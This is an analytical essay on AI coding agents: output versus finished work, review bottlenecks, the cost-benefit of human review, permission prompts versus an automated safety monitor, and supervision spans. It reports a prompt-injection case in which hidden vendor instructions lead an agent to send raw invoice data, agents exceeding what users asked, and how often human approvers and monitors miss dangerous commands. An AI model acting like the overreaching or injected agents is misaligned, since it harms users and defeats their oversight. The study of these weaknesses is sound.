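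The two versions differ most on finished work. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues, but in November they estimated an increase of 13.7%. The widely quoted finding that firms wrote more code but finished no more work is therefore out of date, although the new estimate is only on the edge of statistical significance. Taken at face value, the new estimate means that nearly two fifths of the increase in pull requests led to finished work. The estimate may have risen because the agents improved, because firms learned to use them better, or because the set of firms changed.

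Counting issues would miss some of the progress if each issue had become bigger. Chen and Stratton checked for this in the August version by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change.

### From writing code to reviewing it

Firms responded by moving staff from coding to review. Woodruff reports that, in the revision, Chen and Stratton estimate labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour on review rose by 43.4%. Real firms therefore fall between the two cases in the previous section, and the 26% limit on the gain from free code, which assumed fixed staff, is too low for them.

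The same data suggest why more people did not move. In 82.8% of cases, the reviewer already knew the code. A programmer freed by an agent from work on the payment system may not be able to judge a change to the search engine.

In the August version, agents had no measurable effect on employment. The estimate for all staff is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a cut of a tenth. At least up to March 2026, a change in engineers' work therefore fits the results better than a large reduction in their number. The results are weak evidence about smaller cuts among engineers.

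### Slower reviews at Meta, thinner reviews elsewhere

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs (sets of code changes submitted for review) per developer rose 51% in a year, with agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. Lines of code in the average accepted diff submitted by a person rose 105.9%. If the two figures cover similar diffs, each developer was producing about three times as much code for others to check.

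Over the same year, the share of diffs that Meta's staff reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Adams and colleagues do not say how far the share fell, and they compare Meta only with its own past, so other changes at the company may have contributed. They also had a reason to stress the backlog, since they were introducing an automated reviewer to reduce it. A reviewer at Meta faced both more diffs and longer ones, which could slow reviews even if the code was as good as before. In Chen and Stratton's study, by contrast, pull requests at the Jellyfish firms did not get significantly larger.

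Something similar happened at Assembled, a smaller company. Its chief technology officer, John Wang (2026), reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that after its engineers adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, but they merged only slightly more pull requests.

Other companies merged more of the additional code. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Those who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through the four months she studied. A merged pull request has already been through whatever review the team requires, so this gain comes at a later stage than most of the increases on GitHub, though still before the software is in use.

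*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose managers had told staff to double their productivity. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated reviews came to outnumber human ones. The proportion of changes that engineers merged held steady, as did the proportion they later reversed. Reviewers did not visibly hold the code back there, perhaps because software was doing much of the reviewing.

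People can also keep up by checking less, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. Much the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. *Agentic Code Review* cites industry data in which pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, though the data come from vendors of review and analytics tools.

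These results conflict with Chen and Stratton's, where reviews took longer and reviewers wrote more comments. The simplest explanation is that organisations differ in how strictly they enforce review. Additional code causes delays if approval is required, but people can let more of the code through if approval is only a custom. Average review time across both kinds of organisation could therefore change little even if there were a shortage of reviewers.

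### Are reviewers the cause?

In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, according to Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. However, a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. Chen and Stratton provide better evidence. In the November version, they found that pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to begin, which is what a shortage of reviewers would produce.

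Reviews also took 58.5% longer once they had begun, which a shortage of reviewers explains less easily. Busy reviewers might return to each pull request less often, but a long queue also gives them a reason to hurry. Something else may have made the code harder to approve.

*Poor drafts* are the most obvious possible explanation for why so little of the additional code turned into finished work. Before agents, reviewers at the Jellyfish firms requested changes to about 13% of pull requests. Agents raised that share by 12 percentage points, which Chen and Stratton describe as "nearly doubling", according to Pipeline Mag. If a firm submitted 100 pull requests before adoption, 87 would have passed without a request for changes. After adoption, it submits 123 and about 92 pass. The number needing changes rises from 13 to about 31, so most of the increase consists of pull requests that go back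 to their submitters.

Pipeline Mag goes too far in concluding that the bottleneck is the quality of drafts, not their number, and that adding reviewers may therefore address the wrong problem. Under the retry formula from the previous section, a fall in the pass rate from 87% to 75% means that each accepted pull request needs about 16% more checks. Volume alone adds 23%, so it accounts for the larger part of the combined increase of about 43%. The November figures are broadly consistent with this. Review labour rose 43% and pull requests rose 36%, so if the labour figure measures hours, reviewers spent only about 6% more time on each one. Draft quality may still matter more than the formula suggests if people now find problems that are harder to explain, as the longer comments might indicate.

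Other evidence on quality is mixed. At Meta, an agent that makes routine changes such as removing unused code was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions. That is a fairly good record on well-defined work, but people still had to revise the rest. Describing an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. In the November revision, bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. But bug reports concern code that has passed review, so they could stay level because the drafts were sound or because reviewers caught the errors.

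*Stricter rules* could also cause longer delays and more requests for changes, even if the drafts were no worse. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague looked at the work about once a week. The company had begun to require senior approval for all AI-written code after some of it caused outages. The firm could shorten this kind of delay by authorising a second person to approve changes, even if nobody reviewed any faster.

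The anecdote comes from one of 21 interviews, and nobody has counted how many firms introduced such rules. In the survey Kerner describes, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. Formal rules are therefore unlikely to explain most of the slowdown, though individual reviewers may have become more demanding without them. This explanation also overlaps with the one about poor drafts, since the company tightened its rules because bad code had got through.

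*Weak demand* for more software is consistent with the app store data, where many additional apps found almost no users. It fits the company data less well, because a Jira issue is usually something the firm has asked for, and weak customer demand would not explain why reviewers write more comments. Yet some of the additional code may be worth little to the firm itself. Harjot Gill, who runs the company that sponsored the survey, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, and that this no longer happens. If he is right, reviewers are now rejecting ideas that product managers would once have filtered out, and part of the missing output would not have been worth producing.

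The employment figures are inconclusive. If a firm needs no more software and each engineer can produce more, it should eventually need fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no fall in engineers' employment, but their estimate is imprecise, and firms may take longer than a few months to cut staff.

*Selection* affects how widely the results apply more than whether they are real. Companies that pay Jellyfish to analyse their engineers are probably more disciplined than average, as Woodruff notes, and may be unusually unwilling to let code through unread. The typical firm could have shorter queues and worse code. The GitHub study covers only public projects, so it misses most software that companies write for themselves. A fall between code and finished software appears in both studies, so the choice of sample is unlikely to have caused it. Only the company study measures reviewers' part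 in that fall.

Delay may also explain part of the gap on GitHub, because code written today may ship weeks or months later (Quartz, 2026). In Demirer and colleagues' data, commits jumped as soon as developers adopted interactive agents, while releases rose gradually over the following months. Their last measurement is 30 weeks after adoption, which may be less than one release cycle for a large product.

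## What does human review catch, and when is it worth its cost?

When agents produced more code than people could check, some firms let the code wait for review and others approved it after a quicker look. Which choice was more expensive depends on how many mistakes the reviewers would have caught and what those mistakes would have cost.

For a single item, review pays when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of checking + cost of delay

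The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer notices and stops, so the left-hand side is the average loss that review prevents.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of items, each mistake that gets through costs $1,000, a check costs $5, and waiting costs nothing. Without review, the company loses an average of $20 per item. A reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes saves $12 of that, which is more than the $5 check costs. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves only $2.72, so the company would lose less by skipping the check. Review saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 25% of the mistakes.

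Reviewers also reject good work, and the cost of review should include those false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly sends back 5% of the good items and each costs $20 to sort out, that adds about $1 per item.

Each check becomes less valuable as agents make fewer mistakes. If the error rate fell to 0.2% and each mistake cost $1,000, a reviewer who caught 60% of the mistakes would save only $1.20 per item on average. At that error rate, a $5 check would be worth its cost only if a mistake cost more than about $4,200.

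### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The 13.6% comes from a test of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones, the default for most subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the evidence for the change.

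Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

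Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout a session.

The testers also added very little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. At a 2% error rate and a $1,000 loss per missed error, that improvement is worth about 11 cents per item.

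Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, describes the problem of approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show inattention, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The same users' 39% rejection rate for the plans Claude proposes before it starts work is more informative. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound but not what the user wanted, yet users evidently read them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

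The test setting may have made people look worse than they are. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a developer guarding a company's database might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert. The fall from 17% to 5% is between different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Those who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

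Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run longer. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company's March figures help because they also cover ordinary actions. An earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, pointed out that even at 89%, one dangerous command in nine would still run. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

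The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Business customers who adopted auto mode also shipped about 25% more pull requests, but they too chose the mode themselves and may already have been the keenest users of agents. If auto mode caused even part of that gain, waiting for approval slowed teams down as well as being ineffective.

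### Catch rates when errors are common

Other tests of approval prompts have found much higher catch rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

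With a bare prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. A fourth display arranged the same facts around the consequence, showing that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. With it, volunteers caught 76%, although the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with this display and 16 with the bare prompt. At a 2% error rate and a $1,000 loss per error, the extra 17 seconds of review would prevent about $6 of losses per item. The volunteers also refused 14% of the harmless requests instead of 8%.

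In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of the overreach. They may have welcomed some of what they let through, since 30 of 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read private messages.

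*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over roughly 40,000 plays, the average player caught 66% of the threats. About a third of players caught every threat, but some of them did so by blocking nearly everything.

| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests caught |
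|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |
| Yan | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters | about 34% | 66% |
| Anthropic | one per session | 14% |

The tests used different tasks and different people, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to rarity. But rarity is a likely cause, since someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too. Wauters makes the same point about the game, where players knew threats were coming. Ordinary work is closer to Anthropic's test in this respect.

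If so, both the error rate and the catch rate fall as agents improve. Halving both would cut the value of a check by three quarters. Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to keep reviewers alert, such as rotating them between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often as they tire. All of these take staff time, which adds to the cost of checking.

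### Do people find faults in finished work?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code gives "no genuine assurance", because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. On this view, output review fails for much the same reason as permission prompts.

Reviewers at software firms that adopted agents asked for changes more often than before, which suggests they were not simply approving the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested. The developers thought these changes were worth making, though many of the suggestions probably concerned clarity or style.

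However, much of the agents' code gets no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects and reports that people left review comments on only about 16% of them. Maintainers may have read others without commenting.

Such records cannot show how many faults the reviewers missed, so researchers have to plant faults to find out. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers use a coding agent to write six short Python functions each. For two of the functions, the agent's code contained a fault that the available tests did not reveal. The participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 faults (39%). They readily noticed a problem when a failed test and a comment pointed to it.

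Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skill also seemed to matter, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. Frequent use of agents made no difference.

A catch rate of 39% is nearly three times the rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. If 2% of items contain an error and each error costs $1,000, review at that rate prevents an average loss of about $7.90 per item. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the check is worth its cost as long as it takes less than eight minutes. Professional reviewers who know the code may do better than these participants, but they also have longer and more complicated changes to read.

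Participants were usually confident even when they missed a fault, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of those cases. A company therefore can't learn its catch rate by asking reviewers how thorough they were. It has to plant known errors, or trace later failures back to the reviews that missed them. Feedback may also help reviewers catch more. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success rate on hidden faults rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

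Showing reviewers more of an agent's work does not reliably make them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that browses the web. On one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In a later study, the researchers tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable.

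### When the reviewer is worse than the agent

Review can also make good work worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which resembles output review. People with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

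Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on who was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People who saw the AI's answers were right 69% of the time, four points less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when the AI is wrong.

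Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. That gap was somewhat larger than before, although only 171 of the results allowed the comparison. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, which suggests giving reviewers the parts that they do better than the agent.

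These averages weight every mistake equally, so they are a poor guide for a company that mainly fears expensive ones. A clerk who wrongly blocks ten $20 refunds and stops one fraudulent $10,000 transfer reduces the number of correct decisions but saves the company a lot of money. The research is a stronger argument against having people second-guess routine judgements than against letting them veto rare, costly actions.

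*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reached a harsher conclusion about governments. It surveyed 41 policies and found that most evidence contradicted their shared assumption that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes. Police in London believed a face recognition system's matches about three times as often as they were right. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and detained more people as a result. Green argues that these policies do harm, because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who oversees it. Green would instead require agencies to show that their planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they use the algorithm.

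In Green's examples, the reviewer usually can't find out the right answer at the time, as when a judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. People should catch more errors in work they can check, as a clerk can by comparing a draft entry with the invoice or a programmer can by running the code. Green's demand for evidence also applies to agents, so a company that relies on human approval should know roughly what its reviewers catch.

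### Shared understanding and someone to answer for the work

Error rates don't measure everything review is for. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) argues that software teams also use review to share knowledge, teach junior engineers and give everyone a sense of ownership. The conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied support this. More than 95% of comments by AI reviewers were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked why a change was necessary, discussed testing and explained how things worked.

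These benefits belong on the left-hand side of the rule. In the example with a 13.6% catch rate, review would be worthwhile if they were worth at least $2.28 per item. But an approval given out of habit, without reading the work, provides neither safety nor understanding.

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, replied that review comes too late for most of this. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), she recommends that engineers design together and program in pairs, so that they share their reasoning before an agent writes anything. They would still review major architectural changes, sensitive security boundaries and changes that could affect many systems. Her advice seems right about teaching, since a junior engineer learns more from watching someone solve a problem than from reading the solution. It is less convincing for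 teams whose agents already write most of the code, because joint design needs the same experienced engineers who are short of time to review.

Approval also identifies a person who answers for the work. Houck reports that developers want AI to point out risky changes but do not want it to take final accountability. Customers, auditors and courts may value having a named person even if that person catches few errors. Green warns that such arrangements can move blame from the managers who chose a system to junior staff with little power over it. Accountability makes a reviewer more careful only if the reviewer has the time to check and the authority to refuse. A clerk who must approve 500 payment requests a day has neither, but would still be blamed for a bad payment.

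### Approvals that cost much and catch little

Human review is least worthwhile when people approve routine actions one by one. This interrupts them most often, usually for harmless actions, and gives them little to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most permission prompts in real products show only a raw, single-line command, while plans and displays of edited text give the reviewer much more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything in the script without seeing any of it.

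Companies can remove many of these approval prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't reach the network or files outside its project. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely in a sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. The sandbox limits the loss from a mistake whether or not anyone is paying attention, so approving each command there is worth very little.

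Letting users write their own rules in advance works less well. Another group in Yan's experiment could set each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, to "always allow", "never allow" or "ask". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. They saw 11 prompts, compared with 18 for people asked to approve every action, but blocked only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60%.

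Checking only at the end can also waste time, because an early mistake may spoil all the work that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when a person should check a long task, weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. In a test with 48 people, checks at the calculated points cut the total time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Approving a plan applies the same idea at the earliest possible point, when mistakes take the least time to correct.

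The invoice company's clerk should therefore stop approving each step, such as opening an email or finding the supplier. Whether to review every finished draft depends on the error rate and the size of the invoices. Checking every change to a supplier's bank details is easier to justify. Suppose one such request in 200 is fraudulent, a fraud costs $50,000, and a phone call to the supplier exposes 90% of the frauds. Each call then prevents an average loss of $225 for a few minutes' work. The call catches so many frauds because the clerk learns something from the supplier that was not in the agent's draft.

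## How many agents can one person supervise?

If the clerk in the invoice example no longer approves every step, the clerk has time to supervise other agents. The number depends on how long each agent can work alone and how much attention it needs when it stops. The company can raise that number further if agents ask for help only when they need it, or if the clerk checks only part of the work.

### Attending to several agents in turn

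Engineers met this problem with robots long before AI agents existed. They call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave a formula for it:

fan-out = (time the robot runs alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

One person can supervise seven agents (a fan-out of 7) if each runs for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, because the person can attend to the other six while one runs.

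At that fan-out, the person is always busy and deals with 12 jobs an hour. With a single agent, each job would take 35 minutes, so the person would finish fewer than two an hour and spend most of the time waiting. Running agents in parallel therefore greatly increases output by filling the person's idle time, but it cannot raise output above the T/R ceiling, because each job still needs five minutes of the person's attention. A high fan-out can also be misleading. If an agent took an hour over the same job, the formula would give a fan-out of 13, but the person would still deal with only 12 jobs an hour. Olsen and Goodrich saw the same problem with robots, since slowing a robot down lengthens the time it runs alone.

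The formula treats the five minutes as fixed, although they tend to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide the person's effort into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning its next step and turning the plan into an instruction. They thought understanding the situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Someone who returns to an agent after half an hour has to remember what it was supposed to do and find out what it has done since. If every additional agent adds half a minute to each interaction, 30-minute runs allow about five agents instead of seven, and hour-long runs allow about eight instead of 13.

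The formula also assumes that agents stop one at a time, at regular intervals. In practice, several may stop at once, and the person can help only one at a time. Suppose seven agents each run for an average of 30 minutes and then need an average of five minutes of attention, with both times varying randomly. In the standard queueing model, an agent waits about eight minutes on average for attention, yet the person is idle for nearly a fifth of the time because all seven agents are running. Output is just under 10 jobs an hour instead of 12. With ten agents, output rises to 11.5 jobs an hour, but the average wait more than doubles, to 17 minutes.

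A software agent costs very little while it waits for a person, whereas an idle robot is expensive. If nobody needs the results quickly, it makes sense to run more agents than the formula recommends so that the person is always busy.

The order in which a person attends to agents also matters. Taking them in rotation requires no thought, but the agents that most need help may have to wait. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a guard who watches security cameras in rotation and misses an intruder. If the person chooses which robot to help next, choosing takes longer as the number of robots grows. Ranking the robots automatically by need avoids that effort but can put the wrong ones first. A robot with a broken wheel might always rank first because it makes no progress, even if the best response is to abandon it.

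In their research on people who supervise several robots, Crandall and Cummings (2007) assumed that each robot has an independent task. Programmers often cannot make that assumption about their agents. If two agents edit the same part of a program, someone has to reconcile their changes. Seven agents form 21 pairs that could conflict, so this work may grow much faster than the number of agents.

### Seeing only the exceptions

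A person who visits every agent in turn spends much of the time on work that has gone well. Review by exception avoids this.

The economist Luis Garicano studied a similar arrangement among people in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Workers deal with the common problems and pass the rest to a manager. In a simple version of the model, one manager can support this many workers, a number known as the span of control:

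1/(h(1 − z))

Here z is the share of problems that the workers solve alone, and h is the time the manager spends on each problem referred by the workers, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem.

Suppose an agent handles one case an hour and solves 90% of its cases, so z is 0.9. A person takes six minutes to resolve each remaining case, so h is 0.1. One person can then support 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100 agents. If the agents solved 99% of cases, one person could support 1,000. Remote staff support driverless cars in much the same way, helping when a car runs into difficulty.

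The number of agents is again a poor guide to output. If each agent became ten times faster, h would rise to 1 and the span would fall to 10, but the person would still support 100 cases an hour. Counting invoices is simpler for the invoice company. If 10% of invoices need a person and each takes 12 minutes, a clerk can support 400 invoices a day, compared with 160 when checking every draft.

Garicano's formula assumes that workers know when they cannot solve a problem, but an agent may be wrong without detecting it. Suppose agents get 90 cases in 100 right but flag only five of the ten they get wrong. The person sees half as many cases as if the agents had flagged all ten, so the formula gives a span of 200 agents instead of 100, while 5% of all cases go out wrong. If agents never asked for help, the formula would give an infinite span. A company that chooses agents because they need little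 supervision could therefore end up with the most overconfident ones. To avoid that, it has to check some of the cases that the agents did not flag.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The study could not establish whether it stopped at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In at least some of those cases, the agent presumably should have asked before continuing.

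Fixed rules about which actions need human approval do not depend on the agent noticing its own mistakes. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people approved only those, they would review about one action in 125. But an AI model classified the actions from limited information, and a reversible mistake can still be expensive if nobody notices it in time.

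### One check for many steps

A person can also check an agent's work at fewer points. Approving a plan once can cover hours of work, but it comes too early to catch mistakes in carrying out the plan, so someone still has to check the result.

How much work one check should cover depends on how often the agent's steps fail. In the theory of chained AI steps from Demirer and colleagues, one check covers the whole chain, but a longer chain is more likely to fail. Suppose the agent's time is free, the agent retries any failed chain, and the final check exposes every failure. Human time per step is lowest when the number of steps in the chain is about one divided by the failure rate of a step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the best length is about ten steps. Only 35% of such chains succeed, so the person checks nearly three attempts on average, but this takes about a quarter of the time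 needed to check every step separately. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the best length is about 100 steps.

If reviewers caught only 39% of failures, as in the earlier test with planted faults, 53% of accepted ten-step jobs would contain a fault with one check at the end, and 48% would with a check at every step. The nine additional checks would hardly be worth doing. They would be more valuable if mistakes were easy to see when they happened but hard to detect in the finished work.

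The theory implies that it can be cheaper to give a step to AI even when a person would do it better, because handing it to a person breaks the chain of AI steps. Demirer and colleagues use two examples to show how much the order of steps matters. An agent preparing a lecture can research the topic, draft the slides and think up examples in one go, but in tutoring, such work alternates with questions to the student.

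Data on many occupations, combining ratings of the steps AI could do with records of how people used Claude, provide some evidence for this. The steps AI carried out tended to be next to one another, and AI carried out a smaller share of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps were scattered. However, an AI model supplied the order of the steps, and these patterns do not show that a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one.

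### Sampling

With a sampling audit, human time doesn't have to grow with the volume of work. If 1% of invoices contain an error, the chance that 299 random invoices are all free of errors is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if a clerk checks 299 random invoices and finds no errors, the company can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. This is true whether the agent processed 10,000 invoices or 10 million. At three minutes per invoice, the audit takes the clerk about 15 hours.

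Stricter standards require far more checking. The clerk needs 2,995 items without an error to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, and almost 30,000 to rule out 0.01%. A good agent can also fail the audit by chance. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, a sample of 299 will include at least one error 78% of the time. The company can reduce this risk by checking a larger sample and allowing some errors. For example, 473 items with at most one error rule out a 1% error rate with the same confidence as 299 with none.

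Sampling leaves most individual mistakes uncaught. At an error rate just below 1%, 10 million invoices would include nearly 100,000 bad ones, and the clerk would see at most a handful of them. Rare but serious errors are especially easy to miss. If one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including one. The invoice company would be wise to sample its small, routine payments and check every large one.

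The result also depends on the reviewer noticing the errors in the sample. A clerk who notices only 60% of them needs 498 apparently clean items instead of 299 to rule out a 1% error rate. But sampling makes thorough checking more practical, since a company can allow half an hour for each of 299 invoices but not for each of 10 million. An audit covers only the period the sample came from, so the result may no longer apply if the company switches to a new model or starts receiving a new kind of invoice.

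### How people supervise coding agents

As people gain experience with agents, they appear to move from approving each action to watching and interrupting. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

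Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee agents, not a loss of interest in oversight. That is plausible, because someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. But the data do not show how many mistakes the interruptions caught, and people who stayed for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. This also all happened before auto mode became the default for most subscribers.

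Most turns were too short for one person to supervise many agents. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who needs another 45 seconds to read the result and reply can supervise only two agents. But the longest turns were quickly getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. If a typical turn lasted 45 minutes and needed five minutes of attention, one person could supervise ten agents.

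METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, measured how many agents seven of its technical staff ran at once, using 5,305 of their Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. When at least one agent was active, six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents at a time. The seventh averaged 2.32, or slightly more counting the helpers those agents launched.

METR's heaviest user often had ten or more sessions open, and wrote detailed plans and instructions for verifying the work so that agents could sometimes run alone for one to three hours. One of Olsen and Goodrich's methods for measuring fan-out is to give someone more robots than they can use and count how many are active on average. By this measure, even this user had a fan-out of little more than two. The comparison is rough, because some open sessions may have had no work to do, and the average includes periods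 when one agent was enough.

METR also estimated how much time the agents saved. It used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then divided this by the time the person had spent interacting with the agents. The results ranged from about 2 for the person with the fewest parallel agents to nearly 12 for the person with the most. Parallel work explains only part of this difference, because the person with the most agents ran 2.2 times as many as the person with the fewest but had a time saving 5.5 times as large. Each agent therefore also accomplished more for the attention it received.

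METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain. The AI judge usually estimated longer times than people did, and staff would not otherwise have done some of the tasks. The figures also leave out the rest of the working day. If someone spends four hours working with an agent at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings, their overall speed is only 2.5 times normal.

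### Why lines of code overstate the gain

Anthropic has published much larger numbers for code. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, cites the company's October filing for its stock market listing, which says that engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

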